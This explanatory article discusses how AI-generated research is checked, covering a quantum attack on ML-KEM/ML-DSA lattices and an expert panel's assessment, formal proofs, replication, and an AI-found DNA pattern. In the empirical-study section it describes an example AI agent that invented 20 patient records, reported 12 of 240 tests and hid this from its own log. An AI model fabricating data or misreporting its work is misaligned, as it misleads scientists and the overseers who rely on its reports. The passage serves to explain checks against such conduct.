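A theorem can be correct and still leave people unsure what it means in practice. In November 2026, unreleased Claude models produced new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The most worrying result was a quantum attack on a type of lattice that two US standards use: ML-KEM, which helps create encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

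Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours of AI breakthroughs in code-breaking then spread online, and a group of cryptographers responded by forming the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026) covered the group's formation in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* the day before Anthropic published. The CIRG lists 21 members from universities and industry, who serve in a personal capacity.

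The papers came with Lean proofs, but these could not show whether encrypted data was still safe, which was the public's main question. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, cautioned in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness does not establish every published claim, and he linked to Anthropic's own list of departures.

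CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) answered the practical question. The lattices in question are built from *k* structured components, each of size *n*. Leaving out less important factors, the attack takes about

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

steps, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, this increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get their higher security levels by increasing *k*, so the improvement doesn't help an attacker much there. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

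The result was harder for an expert to judge without the paper. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had seen the paper's title but not the paper when he wrote *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). He concluded that some of the main "post-quantum" systems were not really post-quantum, although he stressed that there was no imminent danger. After Anthropic released the paper, he added an update, quoted by Tsai in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). It said that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, which is the *k* in CIRG's formula. The effect on encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part.

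Both CIRG and Anthropic considered the attack impractical, but Anthropic had concluded that the method could not become a real-world threat. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon and left open whether they would endanger the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. Readers who had only Anthropic's announcement would have had less reason to prepare for a better attack.

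The assessment was also provisional. In a separate review for the security company Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) agreed that there was no practical attack. But Ryan thought the standards agency, NIST, was best placed to decide what the results meant for its standards, and expected that decision to take weeks or months.

Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counted this as evidence that systems based on them are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models searched, which CIRG had to take on trust because no proof checker can confirm it. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. CIRG had itself used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources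 it would need, so its members were also accountable for AI output.

### Repeating an empirical study

A proof checker can't confirm that a drug works. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for AI science that separates arithmetic, which a computer can certify, from empirical support, which later evidence can overturn. When its developers switched off one check, the checker accepted 18 test programs with incomplete support that the full version rejects. Such a check can detect that a claim has no evidence attached, but it can't establish that attached evidence is genuine.

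For empirical results, other people need access to the work itself. Consider the agent that studied 4,200 hospital patients and invented 20 of the records. Different materials would reveal different faults:

- **Code and data together** let another scientist confirm that the reported numbers follow from the data, invented records included. Reading the code could reveal other faults, such as swapped treatment groups.
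- **The raw data** let others try different exclusion rules or look for impossible values. The invented patients would probably still look normal.
- **A full log** could show when the agent filled in the 20 records, or that it had run 240 tests and reported 12.

In this example, the agent kept its own log and left out the invented records. Having the software that runs the agent automatically record every command and file change would be safer. A person or another model would then have to search the log, which could be very long.

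These materials show what happened in one study. A replication, in which another team collects new data, tests whether the finding holds outside that study. The new team would have its own patients, so the invented ones would not affect its results. The replication would also expose most of the chance results. If all 12 reported effects were false, each would have about a 5% chance of looking significant again, so on average only 0.6 of them would.

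A replication can also mislead. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. And if the first study's result reflected some difference between the patients rather than the drug's effect, a second study with the same design could easily have the same flaw.

Replication is much easier when the whole experiment runs on a computer. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. According to The Hacker News (2026), the released material can be used to generate new keys for the smallest version, HAWK-256, and test the attack on them. Anyone with enough computing power can check whether the attack recovers a key. Anthropic estimated that the attack reduced the work from 2^64 to 2^38 steps. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, so other people can only examine the estimates for those.

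Most replications are slower and bring scientists little credit. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, argues that people who publish without checking get the benefits of making a claim and leave everyone else to assess it. Somebody could generate 20 more papers before anyone has finished examining the first. He wants institutions to reward replication and correction, and authors to use AI to check their work before asking others to.

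### A biology finding that needed a laboratory

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that its AI system had made a first discovery there. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese edition of an article by James O'Donnell, Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' reports in experiments.

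A system of 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

The comparison suggests much more than the search could show. The finding and its possible uses involve several separate claims:

| Claim | How to check it | Laboratory needed? |
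|---|---|---|
| The repeats are there | Search the same DNA sequences | No |
| Nobody had described them | Search the literature and ask specialists | No |
| The repeats and the enzyme work together | Alter each of them and see what changes | Yes |
| The enzyme does a particular job in the cell | Test the enzyme directly | Yes |
| People can turn it into a useful tool | Modify it and test it in cells | Yes |

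Critics questioned whether the finding was new and whether it was important. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Narrowing down millions of sequences is still valuable because it helps scientists choose which experiments to run.

A named author could have described the finding more modestly but would have needed the same experiments. The people who ran those experiments know the samples and controls firsthand, so a reader who doubts the result should be able to find out who they were.

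### How the checks compare with a named author

| Check | Cost | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Almost nothing to require; 80 hours to check fully in the earlier example | Any part of any paper, in principle | The author skips the check or lacks the data or skill |
| Formal proof | Little computing for most proofs; expert time to compare the statement with the paper | The logic of a proof | The formal statement differs from the paper, or the checker has a fault |
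| AI counterexample search | Low per paper, plus the time to confirm each finding | False theorems | The model misses the error, or nobody confirms its findings |
| Expert panel | Many hours from scarce specialists | What a result means in practice | The experts depend on what the developer shares |
| Rerunning shared code | Often a few hours | Whether the numbers follow from the data | Errors in the data come out again |
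| Full agent log | Little to record, hours to read | Abandoned tests and altered data | The log is incomplete or nobody reads it |
| Replication | Weeks to years for most experiments | Whether the finding holds in new data | The study is too small or repeats a flaw in the design |

Requiring a named author is the most widely applicable check, since a journal can do it for every paper in every field. But a name shows only that somebody agreed to answer for the work. A formal proof, a counterexample or a repeated experiment provides evidence about the result itself, and that evidence remains useful even if the author has changed jobs or never understood the paper.

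Different checks also suit different papers. Convening 21 cryptographers for a routine paper would make little sense, as would requiring a replication before publishing any clinical study. An editor could require the checks that take little effort for every paper and reserve the more demanding ones for results that people will rely on. Some results need several checks. The lattice papers needed both the formal proofs, which covered the mathematics, and the panel, which covered the consequences.

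### Who chooses the check and corrects the record

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton think this still holds for the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October, and that a person has to examine the definitions before a formal proof can mean anything.

Euler's formula states that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. This works for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to work out exactly which solids the formula applied to. The proof checker Lean could have checked a proof for any precise definition they gave it, but they would still have had to decide which definition they wanted.

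That is a strong argument for human judgement, but DeMillo and Lipton take it too far. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed. They also consider an unreadable proof almost useless. Such a proof may be of little use to a student who wants to learn a new technique, but a cryptographer who needs to know whether an attack exists can use a true theorem without understanding its proof.

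People other than the authors can make these judgements. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the wider Lean community audited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean FRO is also helping to start Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics in which AI systems write everything, people direct and review the plans, and the work undergoes adversarial review. If someone finds a fault in a proof checker, the maintainers of such a library can fix it and rerun every proof, whereas a journal could not ask all its past authors to recheck their papers.

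Institutions are less able to correct work they don't control. CIRG could explain what Anthropic's attack meant, but amending the papers is up to Anthropic, and changing the US standard is up to NIST. An institution that takes over an author's duties therefore needs the power to act on what it finds, and a reader needs to know whom to contact there.

This kind of check also needs enough staff to cover results that few people care about. GPT-6.1 Sol reported major errors in 39 of the 656 earlier papers, and most of those 39 papers will never attract a panel. Normally the author would have to post the corrected version. arXiv could instead attach a confirmed counterexample to the paper's page and give the author a month to respond, so readers would be warned even if the author never replied. But someone would have to settle disputes, and arXiv's volunteer moderators already have more papers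 than they can handle.
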